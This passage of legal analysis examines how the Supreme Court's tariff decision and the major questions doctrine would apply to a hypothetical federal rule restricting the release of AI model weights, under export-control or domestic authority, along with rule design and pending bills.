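Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part in which Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, so it is not a majority holding and does not bind lower courts as one. In that part, Roberts wrote that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century. The government's lawyers had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and had said the tariffs could support international agreements worth $15 trillion. Roberts replied that these stakes dwarfed those of the earlier major questions cases.

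Roberts saw no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes. He warned that emergencies can give a President a pretext for taking over Congress's powers, and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared during the Iran hostage crisis. An agency could not expect to avoid the doctrine before these three justices just by calling a model's release an emergency.

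He was more cautious about foreign affairs. He wrote that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, so Congress would not hand it over in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". This leaves open how the three would treat an export control.

Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the major questions doctrine was unnecessary. Kagan paired IEEPA's nine verbs with the 11 kinds of transaction they apply to, giving 99 possible powers. If the power to regulate imports included tariffs, it would be the only one of the 99 that raised revenue. Jackson also relied on committee reports, which described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

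Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the case weakened the doctrine. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided differently without the doctrine. Barrett wrote separately that she sees it as ordinary interpretation in context, which Levin thinks makes her support nominal at best. He may be underestimating her support, because she still joined the part of the opinion that required clear authorization.

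Barrett's disagreement with Gorsuch could affect a case about model weights. In an earlier opinion, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Few people would take this as permission for two days at an amusement park, though other clues could show that the parent meant to allow it. Barrett might therefore accept evidence from ECRA's history and structure that Congress meant BIS to control AI, while Gorsuch would look for more explicit words.

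### Whether foreign affairs are different

Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He thought IEEPA authorized them clearly enough, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes anyway.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the way the FCC collects money to subsidize phone and internet service, rejecting a claim that Congress had delegated too much power. Justice Kavanaugh agreed and wrote in a concurrence that the major questions doctrine does not reflect what Congress normally intends in national security and foreign policy. In his view, Congress usually wants the President to have flexibility in those areas and writes broad statutes for that reason.

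In the tariff case, he supported this with two older decisions. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court read a law authorizing military force as allowing the detention of an American who had fought with the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although no statute specifically allowed this.

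Gorsuch answered that in both cases the President had some constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces. He would relax the doctrine only where the President has such a power. Otherwise, he argued, the exception could cover almost anything with effects abroad, including the climate and pandemic rules the Court had already rejected.

Gorsuch's test makes export controls harder to defend, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The government could reply that a model able to break into military networks also concerns national defence, where the President has independent power. That argument would be much stronger for a model with a demonstrated ability to attack than for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

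Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept the doctrine at all. He called the question of whether it applies there "at least" open. His count is right, but it doesn't mean six justices would side with BIS, since Kagan and the other two who do not accept the doctrine ruled against the President on an ordinary reading of the statute.

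| Justices | Export version | Domestic version |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Might require clear authorization | Would probably require it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Probably would not, if they see the rule as foreign affairs | Would probably require it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Would read ECRA in the ordinary way | Would read the statute in the ordinary way |

A developer could object that the export version is not about foreign affairs, because it stops Americans from publishing to each other. But Kavanaugh anticipated a similar objection to the tariffs and answered that most foreign affairs measures have significant effects at home.

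### The arguments over the export version

A developer would describe the example rule as a licensing system for a general-purpose technology. People use AI models to write software, study diseases and run businesses, so controlling their publication is a much broader power than controlling a missile part. Commerce first used ECRA to take a released model off the market in June 2026, eight years after Congress passed the statute. The industry's letter against broad restrictions on open models is good evidence of political significance.

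Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, gives this side some support. Writing about the chip controls that began in 2022, he notes that the President has no inherent power to stop a private company from selling civilian products abroad. The government therefore has nothing else to rely on if ECRA does not clearly authorize a control on civilian technology. He also worries that ECRA's "foreign policy" ground is open-ended because it largely depends on the President's view of what US foreign policy requires.

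The government would first point to the text of ECRA, which expressly tells the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items, require licences and prohibit unauthorized exports. Requiring a licence to send weights abroad uses those powers, whereas to impose tariffs the President had to find a taxing power in a statute that never mentioned taxes. Del Terzo accepts this difference. He thinks the tariffs failed because they required a different kind of power from the one Congress had granted, and that the problem may not arise where a statute describes the action more specifically.

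The government also has a decent answer to the objection that such a rule would be novel. ECRA is much newer than the statutes in the eviction and OSHA cases, and AI came up when Congress debated it. BIS had also controlled encryption code posted online, and it left published weights out of its 2025 control for policy reasons. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), by contrast, the Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly said it had no power over tobacco before it tried to regulate cigarettes.

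Finally, keeping dangerous technology from foreign militaries is BIS's usual work. But the developer would cite the OSHA case, in which the Court would not let OSHA treat COVID-19 as a workplace problem just because it was a danger at work, since it was also a danger everywhere else. Similarly, a model that can be used to attack hospitals is dangerous in the hands of foreigners and Americans alike, and BIS has authority only over exports. The government would reply that it is regulating the export itself, and that the developer chose a method of publication that reaches every country at once.

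The government has the stronger argument if officials are mainly worried about foreign users and can prove it. Its position is much weaker if their emails and public statements are all about criminals in the United States, because BIS would then be using a trade power to solve a domestic problem.

### The domestic version

A domestic restriction on release has nearly every sign of a major question. An agency would be using a general statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, in a new way, to control a technology outside its usual work. Justice Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exception would not help the agency, and in other cases he describes himself as a strong proponent of the major questions doctrine.

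Just Security reaches much the same conclusion about mandatory AI licensing. It argues that even a Supreme Court sympathetic to President Trump would not rush to approve a new licensing system for such a large industry without an arguable statutory basis. It contrasts licensing with export controls, which rest on an existing set of statutes and regulations.

The health worker case suggests that, instead of restricting model release, the health department could probably require hospitals that receive federal money to install security updates or keep offline backups, because it already sets conditions for protecting patients. This would help against attacks using any model, including one released from China, but it would not restrict what software companies publish.

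To show good cause for skipping comments on the domestic version, an agency would also have to stress how much harm a release could do. The developer would then quote those passages to argue that the decision is too important for an agency to make without clear authority. The agency can reduce this problem by describing the danger of one model in detail and avoiding general claims about how AI will transform the economy. It should still include the evidence of danger, because the good cause finding would fail without it.

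### How the rule's design changes the risk

No court has decided how many developers or users a model release rule would have to affect before it raised a major question. The example rule directly binds only the few companies that train models above 10^26 operations, and only for 180 days. But those companies' models may have millions of users, most of whom pay nothing to download the weights, so sales figures would understate the rule's effect.

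| Change to the example rule | Likely effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| Cover only models that break into well-defended networks in federal tests | Much lower |
| Raise the threshold to 10^27 operations | Slightly lower |
| Shorten the ban from 180 days to 30 | Slightly lower |
| Renew the ban every 180 days | Higher |
| Replace it with permanent licensing of all large models | Much higher |

The test-based threshold helps the government most because it makes the rule look like weapons control. It reduces the number of developers the rule affects and gives the government a reason to invoke the President's defence powers under Gorsuch's test. Raising the computing threshold also reduces the number of developers affected, but it does not show that the remaining models are dangerous.

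A short time limit probably affects whether a judge suspends the rule more than whether the rule is lawful. The eviction ban and the OSHA rule were both temporary, and both failed in court. Still, the example rule would disrupt much less than either, and a court could reasonably decide that a single pause on a few releases is not a question of vast significance.

Narrowing the rule won't help much if BIS defends it with a theory that puts no limit on its authority. In the eviction case, the Court considered what else the CDC could do under its reading of the statute. If BIS argues that it may control any online file because foreigners can download it, a judge will ask whether it could also require licenses for news sites. BIS would do better to limit its theory to files that give a foreign military a significant new capability, as with the foreign affairs exemption, but this narrower theory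 would not justify covering every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Raising the doctrine against an export rule

ECRA's bar on APA review makes the major questions doctrine hard to use before the government brings an enforcement case. A developer bringing an ultra vires claim must show that Congress clearly forbade what BIS did, whereas the major questions doctrine requires BIS to show that Congress clearly allowed it. If ECRA is unclear, the developer loses the ultra vires claim, even though it would win under the major questions doctrine.

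In 2022 Judge Katsas ruled that ordinary rules of interpretation cannot create such a prohibition, which favours the government. If Justice Barrett is right that the major questions doctrine is ordinary interpretation, Katsas's reasoning seems to cover the doctrine too. Justice Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a protection for the separation of powers, which gives the developer a better argument that it should apply in every kind of case. A court could respond that the claim is still only statutory, following *Dalton v. Specter*.

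The developer could also point out that the justices in *Learning Resources* decided for themselves what IEEPA authorizes, instead of asking whether the President had broken a clear prohibition. The government would reply that Congress gave the Court of International Trade power to hear tariff cases but deliberately barred the usual way of challenging export controls. A lower court would probably accept that reply.

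The doctrine would be easier to use as a defence to a prosecution, but few companies would risk being prosecuted. Del Terzo notes that companies also tend to avoid challenging export controls because suing draws their regulator's attention.

### Bills that would supply clear authority

Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a statute, and several bills would partly do so. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid developers to deploy models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The government would have clear power to require testing, but its power to refuse a release because of the results would be much less clear. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in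 early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have amended ECRA to give BIS express power over exports of certain AI systems. A House committee approved it that May, but Congress never passed it. The Remote Access Security Act would not settle whether BIS can stop an open release, because it concerns only remote access.

A developer would cite these bills as evidence that Congress has considered the power and withheld it, as in the coal case. The inference is fairly weak so far. Congress has not voted down a licence for open weights, and members may support a bill only to remove doubt about whether BIS already has the power. The argument would be stronger if Congress repeatedly rejected a bill giving BIS this power and BIS then issued the rule anyway.

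The TikTok case shows that a statute can succeed where an emergency order failed. After courts blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the app under IEEPA, Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The process took more than four years, which is too slow to stop an imminent release of model weights, but Congress could authorize emergency action on weights in advance.

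The wording could be simple. Gorsuch wrote in the tariff case that Congress could have authorized tariffs without using that word, for instance by referring to "monetary exactions on foreign imports". For model weights, a sentence such as "The Secretary may require a licence before any person makes the weights of an AI model publicly available" would probably be clear enough. Congress could add a danger threshold, a time limit and a quick route to court. A developer could still argue that the law violated the First Amendment.
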